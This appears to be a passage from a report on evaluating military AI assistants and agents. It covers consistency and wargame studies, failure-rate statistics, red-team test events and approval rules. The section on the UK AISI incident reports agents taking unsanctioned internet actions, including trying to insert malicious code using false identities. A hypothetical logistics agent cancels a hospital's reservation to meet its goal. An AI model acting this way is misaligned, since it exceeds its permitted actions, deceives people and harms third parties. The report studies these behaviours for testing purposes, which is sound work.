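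Each model read a briefing and recommended a course of action to the American president in its own words. The researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared all 190 possible pairs and averaged the results. They repeated this 20 times for each model.

The inconsistency score is based on BERTScore, which measures how similar two answers are in meaning. BERTScore turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text, then matches it with the most similar token in the other answer. The inconsistency score is one minus the BERTScore, so it ranges from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for texts with nothing in common.

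To interpret the scores in between, the researchers had a language model alter a set of ordinary answers. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed at least somewhat in meaning.

All five models were more inconsistent than rewording alone would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most. Two GPT-4 answers, a pair that scored 0.73, both recommended going to the United Nations. But one also recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more personnel for now, while the other recommended spending $200 million to get automated defences to the naval task force faster.

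The answers became more alike when the story continued with an American ship misfiring and causing Chinese casualties. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable options. Replacing the countries' names with colours made little difference for most models.

Part of the inconsistency comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The main experiment used the default, 1.0. Lowering it to 0.2 made the OpenAI models more consistent, but their answers still differed more than rewording would explain. The researchers then set the temperature to zero and gave these models 20 versions of the briefing that differed only in wording. The advice still varied, and for most of the models it varied about as much as it had at 0.2. A headquarters therefore can't get consistent advice just by setting the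 temperature to zero, because two officers will rarely phrase a question identically.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that rewording can cause more inconsistency than randomness does. The detailed results support this only for a second set of prompts, which also changed the crisis, the model's role or the country making the decision. Where the meaning stayed the same, rewording caused no more inconsistency than the lowest temperature tested.

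It is hard to know how worrying the scores are, because two experienced staff officers would also write different plans and the study has no human comparison. The score treats a harmless extra paragraph as inconsistency, but it would probably barely move if one word in a long answer changed from "open" to "blocked". For the road assistant, testers should count how often the verdict changes when they repeat or rephrase the question. They would still need the reference answers, since an assistant that relies on an outdated report can give the same wrong answer every time.

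### Civilian targets in 90 simulated crises

Drinkall scored models by the kinds of targets they chose. The study used GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, which are also now old. In each simulation, one model controlled all six fictional countries in a military crisis lasting 14 turns. On each turn, each country could choose three actions from a list of 30. Half were non-lethal or diplomatic. The other half were strikes, with five each on military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals, and "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

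Each model ran 30 crisis simulations, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian targets as apparent breaches of the principle of distinction, the legal rule that armies must aim only at military targets. A strike on a dual-use target may be lawful, but it needs a careful assessment of the harm to civilians.

Drinkall measured that harm by giving each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks in the past ten years. A bridge counts as 5 casualties, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210.

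| Result | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

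All three models chose civilian targets, and the expected harm per strike rose as the crisis went on. A test that stopped after the first few turns would have missed much of this.

The models did mostly avoid civilian targets, however. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices per simulation. Random choices would produce an average of 42 civilian strikes, but even Llama averaged fewer than four. Gemini's 27 civilian strikes all fell in about five of its 30 simulations, and Llama's 104 in about 20. Both models averaged roughly five strikes in those simulations, so the models differed mainly in how often a simulation had any civilian strikes.

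Clustering also means the evidence amounts to 30 simulations per model rather than thousands of separate choices. Gemini's rate of one simulation in six could reflect a true rate anywhere from 6 to 35 per cent. Llama was clearly more likely than either of the others to strike a civilian target at least once. The abstract contrasts Llama's average of 28.4 expected casualties per strike with Gemini's 17.6, but that difference was not statistically significant after Drinkall corrected for the number of comparisons.

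The study found little sign of regional bias, though Gemini chose 82 per cent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56 per cent more in Eastern Europe. Llama chose 48 per cent more in Eastern Europe. Most other regional differences were not significant, but the study ran only ten simulations per region for each model, so it could have missed a fairly large bias.

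Drinkall acknowledges that a list of 30 actions, 15 of them strikes, may have encouraged aggression. The casualty figures don't account for the time of day or how many people live nearby, and one strike on a hospital counts as much as 42 on bridges. The study has no human players for comparison, and its models played governments, whereas an assistant advises an officer who can refuse.

Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military planning also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. That seems right for these three models in this game. An army couldn't rely on the ranking, but it could repeat the test with the model version, instructions and documents it plans to use.

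### How many clean trials a claim needs

Thirty simulations can show that a problem exists, but they can't show that it is rare. Suppose an assistant has a chance *p* of failing on any one trial, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

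Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 30 trials without a failure, the testers can claim only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. After 300, they can claim that it is below about 1 per cent. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure (the exact figure is 2,995).

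Even a good assistant can easily fail this test. One with a true failure rate of one in 3,000 has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Testers can allow for this by planning a longer test that permits one or two failures. With one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim needs around 4,700 trials. With two, it needs around 6,300. Testers have to choose the number of trials beforehand. If the developers fix the assistant after a failure, the earlier clean trials no longer count in full, because they tested different software.

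Marking the answers often takes the most time. One person needs 100 hours to mark 3,000 answers at two minutes each. An automatic grader is faster, but if it overlooks one failure in five, the test needs 3,750 trials instead of 3,000 for a clean record to be equally strong evidence.

The trials also have to be independent. Asking 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 answers, but mostly shows how the assistant handles those 30 questions. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of disguised drone boats, has a similar problem. It tested whether a printable pattern on the hull could make camera software label a hostile vessel as harmless. The pattern never succeeded in 420 attempts, so the 3/*n* rule puts its success rate below about 0.7 per cent. But the attempts appear to reuse about 35 images. If attempts on the same image tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer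 to that from 35 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 8.6 per cent.

The same study shows why testers should list every kind of error that matters. An attacker with full knowledge of the software could make a small detection model miss the vessel completely in 6 of 33 images, and a large one in 8 of 35. A test that counted only false "harmless" labels would have given both models a perfect score. Radar could still pick up the vessel, and the study assumes that another check would notice a radar track with no matching camera detection.

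### Changed conditions and enemies who adapt

The 3/*n* rule holds only while the assistant gets the same mix of questions as in the test. Suppose it passes 3,000 trials about roads without an error, but only 60 of them involve flooding. The upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000 for the whole set, but 3/60, or 1 in 20, for floods. When the river rises and every question is about flooded roads, the officer can rely only on the flood bound. Testers can run extra trials in the rare conditions that matter most and report those results separately. In the boat study, severe glare and spray raised the rate of missed vessels by up to 22 percentage points.

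It is harder to test how the assistant will perform against an enemy than in a flood, because an enemy can choose the conditions. If one document in 10,000 happens to contain text that makes the assistant fail, it has little effect on the average failure rate. But an enemy who discovers the text can put it in every document he expects the assistant to read. The failure rate then depends on how hard the weakness is to find and use, which random trials can't measure.

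NIST argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers keep looking for new methods and adapt them to a particular target and its defences. It recommends competitions in which people try to break real models. RAND, an American research institute, draws a lesson from the wartime contest between radar and the devices that countered it. Each side's success depended on how fast it noticed that the enemy had defeated its equipment, withdrew that equipment and sent out a replacement. A test of an assistant could measure how long its operators take to notice an attack.

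### The Robust AI Test Events

Crane, the navy laboratory that leads the technical side of the Trusted AI programme, has run competitions of this kind, called Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Events (RAITE). It held the first two at Muscatatuck Training Center in Indiana in September 2023 and October 2024.

Participants from universities, companies and government divide into three teams. The blue team runs an AI system assigned a task. The red team tries to stop the system from working, either through cyberattacks or by changing what its sensors detect. The purple team observes both teams, collects data and measures the results.

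*NSWC Crane hosts first Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event* (Gray, 2023) describes the 2023 event, which had nearly 50 participants and a scenario about an attack on a company's headquarters. The blue team used software that detects people to track intruders while the red team interfered. Teams saw the results at once and could design and use new attacks during the event, so the blue team faced opponents who were learning, which a fixed set of test questions would not provide. Tim Kelley, one of the organisers, explained that developers often miss weaknesses because they test a system under their own assumptions. Alex Kiefer, an Indiana University student who took part, said the event exposed problems that the models' training had not covered.

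The second event added autonomous vehicles on land, in the air and on water, along with cyber defence and critical infrastructure. According to *NSWC Crane looks to expand its AI efforts through annual RAITE event* (Gray, 2024), a Notre Dame team demonstrated a group of cheap robots that used large language models. The robots adjusted their image recognition under different attacks while searching for a mock bomb.

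The plan for 2025 was the first to give language models a scenario of their own. In NSWC Crane's *Special Notice/Request for Information* (2025), the blue team runs a language model on local equipment, and its operator works through a set list of prompts or actions. The red team tries to make the model perform worse or to reduce the operator's confidence in it. Even if the model stayed accurate, an enemy who made officers distrust it would do real harm. A set list of prompts makes models easier to compare, but it covers only a few of the questions staff would ask. Another scenario lets red teams tamper with a vision or language model before the event.

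The notice gave New Mexico as the tentative site, and Intelligence Community News' *Greystones Group to join RAITE 2025* (2025) places the event in the town of Playas in late October. It is unclear whether the event went ahead. The AI news page of NAVSEA, the naval command that Crane belongs to, includes items up to July 2026 but nothing on RAITE after December 2024.

Few results from the events are public. Crane's two articles don't include detection rates, with or without attacks. Tyler Fitzsimmons, who leads RAITE, said after the first event that each team had completed its tracking software or its attack. That suggests the software and attacks all ran, but it doesn't show how often the attacks worked. The AOC (2025), an association for electromagnetic warfare specialists, listed a talk by Fitzsimmons on the events' "Approach and Outcomes" in the agenda for a July 2025 conference. The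 University of Florida's *RAITE CV MLOps* page describes a dataset from the 2024 event that covers 51 attacks on a vision system over three days. Other researchers could use the dataset to test their own software.

Some of this silence is understandable, because a detailed list of attacks that work would help an enemy. The events are unclassified, but NSWC Crane reminds universities with defence contracts that those contracts may limit what they publish. Crane could still release miss rates before and during attacks without describing how the attacks work. The events are evidence that the Navy has a realistic way to test AI, but until Crane releases those rates, outsiders can't tell how well any system did.

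### Recording what an agent does outside its task

Testers also need a log of an agent's actions. They can judge a chat assistant from its answers, but an agent also opens files, sends messages and changes records, and it can do damage while completing its task.

During a routine evaluation in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI had given the agents a cyber security challenge on a simulated network, running it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 such actions in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer refused. AISI's investigation has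 found no resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined, but by the 3/*n* rule, that is compatible with a true rate of almost 7 per cent. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

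These rates don't apply to an assistant in ordinary use. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to find out how much the models could do. It didn't tell them to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. But AISI reports that agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

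A score for solving the challenge would not have shown any of this. AISI noticed only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine. It then stopped all the runs within an hour. It is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, tighter controls on internet access, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules.

For a military agent, testers could write a list of permitted actions, log everything the agent does, and count any action outside the list separately from success at the task. A full log would show where an early mistake spoiled later steps. The agent should work on copies of real systems so it can't order real parts or send real messages. Testers could run the test with the filters on to see how the agent is likely to behave in the field, then with them off to see how much of that behavior depends on the filters.

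Some test tasks should be impossible within the rules, to see whether the agent stops and reports the problem. Suppose a logistics agent has to deliver fuel by 18:00, but every truck is already reserved. The agent cancels a field hospital's reservation and produces a plan that delivers the fuel at 17:40. A tester who read only the plan, and not the log that records the cancellation, would mark it as a success.

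## Testing the assistant with its users and approving it for use

Tests of the assistant alone leave out the officer who reads its answers, and she can make the result much better or much worse. Suppose, as before, that she is right about roads 80 per cent of the time and the assistant 90 per cent, with independent errors. The pair would be right 98 per cent of the time if she always chose the right answer when they disagreed, but 72 per cent if she always chose the wrong one, which is worse than she would do alone.

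Nobody chooses that badly, but an officer and the assistant together can easily do worse than the assistant's 90 per cent. The officer may override it on roads she knows well, not realising that her knowledge is a week old. She may also skim its longer answers and miss the sentence that matters. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, cautions that technical measures of a system may not directly reflect how it performs in operations.

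### A trial with three conditions

A useful trial compares crews alone, the assistant alone, and crews with the assistant. For example, 20 crews of three logistics staff could each answer 40 questions about roads, 20 with the assistant and 20 without it, using the same files. Half the crews would start with the assistant, and the testers would swap the two sets of questions between crews, so that neither practice nor an easier set favoured one condition. To test the assistant alone, they would treat its first answer as the decision.

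The crews should be typical users without expert help, unlike the soldiers who practised with Maven's engineers beside them.

The testers plant errors in four of each crew's 20 assisted answers, for instance by making the assistant overlook a report of mines. The crew must be able to find the contrary evidence in the files, since otherwise they could catch the errors only by luck. Crews get ten minutes for half of the questions and two minutes for the rest. The testers also cut the network for half an hour without warning. An assistant on a remote server then stops answering, while one on a laptop keeps answering from files that nobody is updating, which is harder to notice.

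| Measure | How to record it | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | Compare each decision with the true state of the road, and weight errors by the harm they would do | A good average conceals a few disastrous decisions |
| Missed errors | Count the wrong answers that the crew accepted, and separately the right ones it rejected | A crew that rejects everything misses nothing |
| Time | Measure from the question to the final decision, including checks and corrections | A crew is fast because it doesn't check |
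| Workload | Ask for a short rating after each block of questions, and track performance on a second task | Effort is low because people have stopped paying attention |
| Recovery | Measure the minutes until the crew notices a failure, and until it works as well as it did unaided | Testers leave out crews that never noticed |

The Department of Defense has a similar list in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems. It requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and how well they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Two other items on the list are weaker. The manual uses "workload" to mean how much work the system can handle, so a test could satisfy that item without measuring the strain on the crew. The list also includes whether confidence exists between the user and the system, but it would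 be more useful to know whether that confidence is justified.

Comparing the three conditions shows whether the assistant helps the crews and whether the crews improve on the assistant, but the second result can depend on how errors are weighted. Suppose that over 400 decisions, leaving out the planted errors, crews alone are right 80 per cent of the time, the assistant alone 90 per cent and the two together 87 per cent. The assistant has helped the crews, but they have overridden it too often to match its accuracy. If the assistant's 40 errors include 20 convoys sent down blocked roads, and the 52 joint errors include only five, the crews have still prevented most of the serious harm. With ten penalty points for a blocked road and one for an unnecessary detour, the assistant alone gets 220 points and the joint crews get 97. Telling the crews to obey the assistant would therefore raise both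 their accuracy and their penalty score.

### Twenty crews without a failure

Suppose that none of the 20 crews, working with the assistant, sends a convoy down a mined road. If each crew has the same chance *p* of doing so at least once in such a trial, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 14 per cent of crews. (The 3/*n* rule gives 15 per cent because it slightly overestimates the bound for small samples.) Lowering the bound to 5 per cent would take 59 crews without a failure, and lowering it to 1 per cent would take 299, or almost 900 people in crews of three.

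It is tempting to count the 400 assisted decisions instead, which would put the failure rate per decision below 0.75 per cent. But decisions by one crew resemble each other, because the same three people make them with the same habits. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 when a crew's decisions are no more alike than decisions by different crews, and 1 when each crew either always fails or never does. If each crew makes *m* decisions and there are *N* in total, they are worth about this many independent decisions:

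*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.1, the 400 decisions are equivalent to about 138 independent ones, and the bound rises to 2.2 per cent. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to 20, and the bound returns to 14 per cent.

Comparisons between small groups of crews can also detect only large differences. Suppose four of 20 crews failed without the assistant and none of another 20 failed with it. If the assistant had no effect, all four failures would still fall in one group about 11 per cent of the time, so most researchers would not accept the result as proof that the assistant had helped.

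Testers can still use a small trial to estimate how often crews catch errors, and combine that rate with the assistant's error rate from a larger test without crews. Suppose 1 per cent of answers in the larger test are wrong, and the crews catch 60 of the 80 planted errors in the trial. About 0.25 per cent of answers would then be both wrong and accepted. This estimate is probably optimistic, because a crew that meets an error in every fifth answer will be more suspicious than one that meets one in every hundredth.

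### The Air Force's DASH trials

The best-known American trials of AI-generated plans are the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The plans, called "courses of action", are sequences of steps for carrying out a commander's intent. They specify, for example, which aircraft should attack a target and what support those aircraft need.

In the second sprint, human-only teams competed against human-machine teams, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude recalled that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. The software therefore averaged 0.8 seconds per plan and the operators 320, which matches the claim in Breaking Defense (2025) that the software was about 400 times faster. It finished its full set of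 plans 120 times faster than the operators finished theirs.

Claude also said that the AI's plans were not all viable and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. Both accounts can be true if the human plans were often unworkable too. The article also estimates that changing a single algorithm would, in one case, have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, but the trial did not test that change.

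Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours to read all those for one problem, so the software would have to rank them. The officer would depend on the ranking as much as on the solutions themselves.

The third sprint tested seven tools, six from industry and one from an Air Force innovation team, with American, Canadian and British operators in Las Vegas. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports these results:

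| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Viable and tactically valid plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

Col. John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the sprints, said the software was "up to 90% faster". A drop from 19 minutes to under one is about 95 per cent, so he may have been using a different baseline.

The 97 per cent is the best score among several tools, while the 48 per cent describes people in general. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results inflates its score. If all seven tools had a true rate of 90 per cent and each produced 30 plans, the best would score about 97 per cent on average through luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97 and 48, but a fair comparison would set the typical tool against the typical crew, or the best tool against the best crew. Henley doesn't say who judged the plans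 or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

The published results also omit the most important figure, the share of plans that were valid when operators and software worked together. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, an operator, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" that gave her a starting point, so at least some people corrected the software's plans. She was sceptical at first and came to trust the software more, but without that figure nobody can tell whether her increased trust made the plans better.

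Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant outputs. That is encouraging, but without knowing how many outputs the team checked, readers can't tell how common hallucinations might be. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so human controllers added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The results are good evidence that software can quickly draft many plausible plans in a simulation, but they do not yet show that a staff chooses better plans with it.

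### The Trusted AI Challenge

The Systems Engineering Research Center, a Pentagon-funded university network managed by Stevens Institute of Technology, ran a competition on designing trustworthy systems. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering* (Meno and Saliba, 2025) describes the competition's mission, Operation Safe Passage. Each team had to design a control system to guide troops through a minefield, balancing speed against safety. Drones scanned the ground, an AI estimator and a human expert judged where the mines were, and ground robots cleared a path.

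The reliability of the estimator and the expert varied, and the teams had to use them as supplied. The aim was to build a trustworthy system from less trustworthy parts. A unit that buys a commercial language model is in the same position.

The competition had three stages, called heats:

1. In concept development, teams proposed a design and wrote down their assumptions about trust.
2. In the prototype demonstration, they built working versions.
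3. In "lethality integration", they added harsher environments, more agents and explicit lethal effects.

Judges rated their agreement with twelve positively worded statements on a seven-point scale. The organisers dropped the highest and lowest scores and counted only judges from industry and the sponsor, to avoid academic bias. Excluding academic judges was sensible because Stevens and Virginia Tech, where Meno works, both entered teams.

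Six teams finished, and Arizona withdrew before the final heat. George Washington University built a framework for comparing ways for people and AI to work together, and Purdue extended it with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The University of Virginia combined reinforcement learning with explainable statistics and risk monitoring. Stevens relied on statistical analysis of many random simulations, Old Dominion built a modular simulator, and Virginia Tech added trust to a standard engineering process. Meno and Saliba's recommendations include writing explicit requirements for trust, testing repeatedly and building simulations with people in them.

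The ratings can show which designs persuaded experienced engineers, but not how many soldiers would have crossed the minefield alive. Judges may well spot a missing safety step that a simulation would not reveal. However, wording every statement positively may inflate the scores, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. The organisers could have run every design on the same 1,000 hidden minefields and measured missed mines, casualties and time. Meno and Saliba leave human participation in decisions and ways to assess how trust falls and recovers for future work, so the competition is better evidence about design methods than about how users would behave.

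### Permission to run and fitness for a task

The assistant on an officer's screen has probably been approved for her network rather than for her job, though she may assume otherwise. Military software normally needs an authority to operate, a formal decision to accept the security risk of running it on a particular network. It covers matters such as who can see the data and how easily an intruder could get in. GenAI.mil's Impact Level 5 is a security rating of this kind. Neither approval measures accuracy, so an assistant could deserve both and still be wrong about roads half the time.

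The Pentagon's September 2026 rules for AI coding tools illustrate the difference. According to MeriTalk, developers of proprietary software may use only AI services that have formal cybersecurity approval. The supplier must guarantee that it will not use government data and prompts to train outside models, and must let officials audit use of the service. Under the same rules, people review the quality of the code separately.

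The strictest American approval process for military autonomy doesn't cover most assistants. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

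The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to a chatbot for memos or road reports. Targeting software is harder to classify. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out possible targets to operators or rank selected ones, as long as an operator still chooses what to attack. Such systems need realistic testing but not the senior review. The directive would therefore require this testing for software like Maven if it counts as part of a weapon, but not if it is only a tool that informs its users. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

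The directive may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. No published update has been found. Tan (2026) wrote in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that people still disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant. The memorandum also ordered a policy for governing AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard methods for testing it within 120, though officials may keep some of the methods classified.

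The largest gap for an assistant is in the rules on operational testing. The Department of Defense's testing manual, which requires the user measures described above, does not apply to generative AI. The department planned to extend it once testing procedures matured. A general instruction, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers systems bought through the formal acquisition process, probably including language models, but testers would have no AI-specific procedure to follow. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on the earlier tests that engineers run during development.

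| Decision | Who makes it | Does it cover a language-model staff assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| May it run on this network? | The official who accepts the security risk | Yes |
| May the department field this autonomous weapon? | Three senior officials, twice | No, unless it is part of such a weapon |
| Is the operational test plan adequate? | The operational test office, for programmes on its oversight list | Possibly, but the AI manual excludes generative AI |
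| Should this staff rely on it for this task? | In practice, the commander | Yes, usually without test results |

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Its staffing may have changed since, but 46 people could not run user trials for every assistant in the department.

### Fast release or testing first

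The January 2026 AI strategy makes the ability to deploy new models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for future purchases, according to Holland & Knight. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. The strategy lists testing, certification and authorities to operate among the possible "blockers."

In principle, the board could therefore waive the testing manual, which is department policy, but not a test that Congress requires by law. However, AFACPO's *January 9 Memoranda Set New Direction for Innovation Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists continuous test and evaluation among the strategy's features, alongside rapid model updates.

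Emil Michael, who oversees the department's AI work, argues that "speed defines victory in the AI era", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that he believes the department has long deployed too little AI. Similarly, Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth considers obstacles to testing and network approval to be operational risks, not just bureaucratic inconveniences. A soldier who waits a year for a better tool has to use a worse one until then, even if an enemy does not wait.

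Wide release can also reveal failures that are too rare to show up in most trials. GenAI.mil's users had sent 57 million prompts by May 2026. A fault that appears once in 100,000 prompts would have appeared about 570 times in that use, but almost certainly not at all in a trial with 400 assisted decisions.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, fears the department will put policies into effect too fast to think through the consequences. He is particularly worried about removing people from decisions to kill. The article adds that Directive 3000.09 contains no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does require rigorous and realistic tests of weapons that use AI, but leaves the methods and pass marks to others.

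The department's test office also made a case for testing before use. Its 2024 manual requires testers to keep a set of test data that developers never see, and to include conditions unlike those in the training data. Developers who have seen the test data can raise the score without improving the tool, and conditions that are rare in peacetime may be common on the first day of a war. Ordinary use before the war would not reveal that a score was inflated or that the tool failed in wartime conditions.

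Feedback from use works well when users soon find out that an answer was wrong, can report it and haven't lost much. A clerk whose travel form comes back with an error meets all three conditions. An analyst who dismisses a real target on the assistant's advice may never learn of the mistake, and one who approves a wrong target learns too late. It is therefore sensible to release drafting tools quickly, but to test first when errors are hard to see or impossible to undo. The same chatbot would then need separate approvals for different uses, so a single network approval wouldn't be enough.

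The 30-day target makes user trials difficult. If each crew needs two days and a site can host one crew at a time, 20 crews take 40 working days, and the department may have replaced the model by then. Testers could run their fixed questions on every new version overnight and reserve full trials for larger changes, but they would need to decide in advance which changes are large enough to require a full trial.

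### What should trigger a retest

An update that makes the assistant more accurate can still harm the team's performance. Suppose the old version gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. The new version corrects 85 of those errors but introduces 45 others, so it gets 60 wrong and its accuracy rises from 90 to 94 per cent. The staff knew where the old version was weak and caught 80 per cent of its errors, missing 20. They still catch 80 per cent of the 15 old errors that remain, but only 20 per cent of the 45 new ones, because these occur in areas where the assistant used to be reliable. They now miss 39 errors, nearly twice as many as before.

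The Pentagon's existing rules contain useful triggers, although they apply mainly to other systems. For autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's directive requires a new senior review when the algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The Department of Defense's testing manual asks each programme to set its own criteria for retesting after fielding, to watch for shifts in the data and to support a return to an earlier version if performance falls. A unit with a staff assistant could adapt these as follows:

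| Change | What could go wrong | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | New errors in areas users trust | All fixed questions, then a short user trial if the errors have moved |
| New data or manuals | The search finds the wrong edition or misses a new format | Questions that depend on the new material, and a sample of the old ones |
| New task | Old results don't apply | New questions with their own reference answers, and a user trial |
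| New supplier | Everything above, plus different refusals and a different style of answer | The full set of tests |

A change of season, front or enemy should also trigger a retest, even if the software has not changed. A cluster of complaints should trigger one as well, as should a sudden fall in how often users reject the assistant's answers, since that fall may mean they have stopped checking them.

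Testing and approval don't work if the supplier changes the model without telling anyone. The coding rules require teams to record the models and versions they use, which would be a good rule for staff assistants too. The White House memorandum goes further and asks agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

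### The Anthropic dispute

A unit may also have to change suppliers for reasons unrelated to the assistant's performance. According to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. In September 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift its limits, and the company agreed to drop all but two, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

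The talks broke down. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

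Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic had no backdoor into models deployed in national security systems. She held that its technology was no riskier than "any other 'black box' artificial intelligence model" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*).

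In the case about the other statute, a federal appeals panel in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority held that, whatever Anthropic's motives, officials had reasonably feared it might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

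On 18 November the government urged the full D.C. Circuit to refuse the rehearing that Anthropic had requested in October (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided as of 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are little evidence for a forecast.

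Testing could settle part of the disagreement. Testers can find out whether Claude refuses a given lawful task by giving it the task many times, and they can test any replacement the same way. Testing can't show whether a supplier will change a later version, so control over updates matters to both sides' arguments.

The court cases were about whether the label was lawful, so they don't establish whether another model could do Claude's work equally well. Staff who had learned Claude's weaknesses would have to learn those of its successor, and any instructions or document searches tuned to Claude might work less well with the new model. Agencies could have to replace other models too, because the White House memorandum directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The memorandum allows temporary exceptions of up to a year, which is enough time for a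 proper user trial if the testers already have their questions, planted errors and crews.

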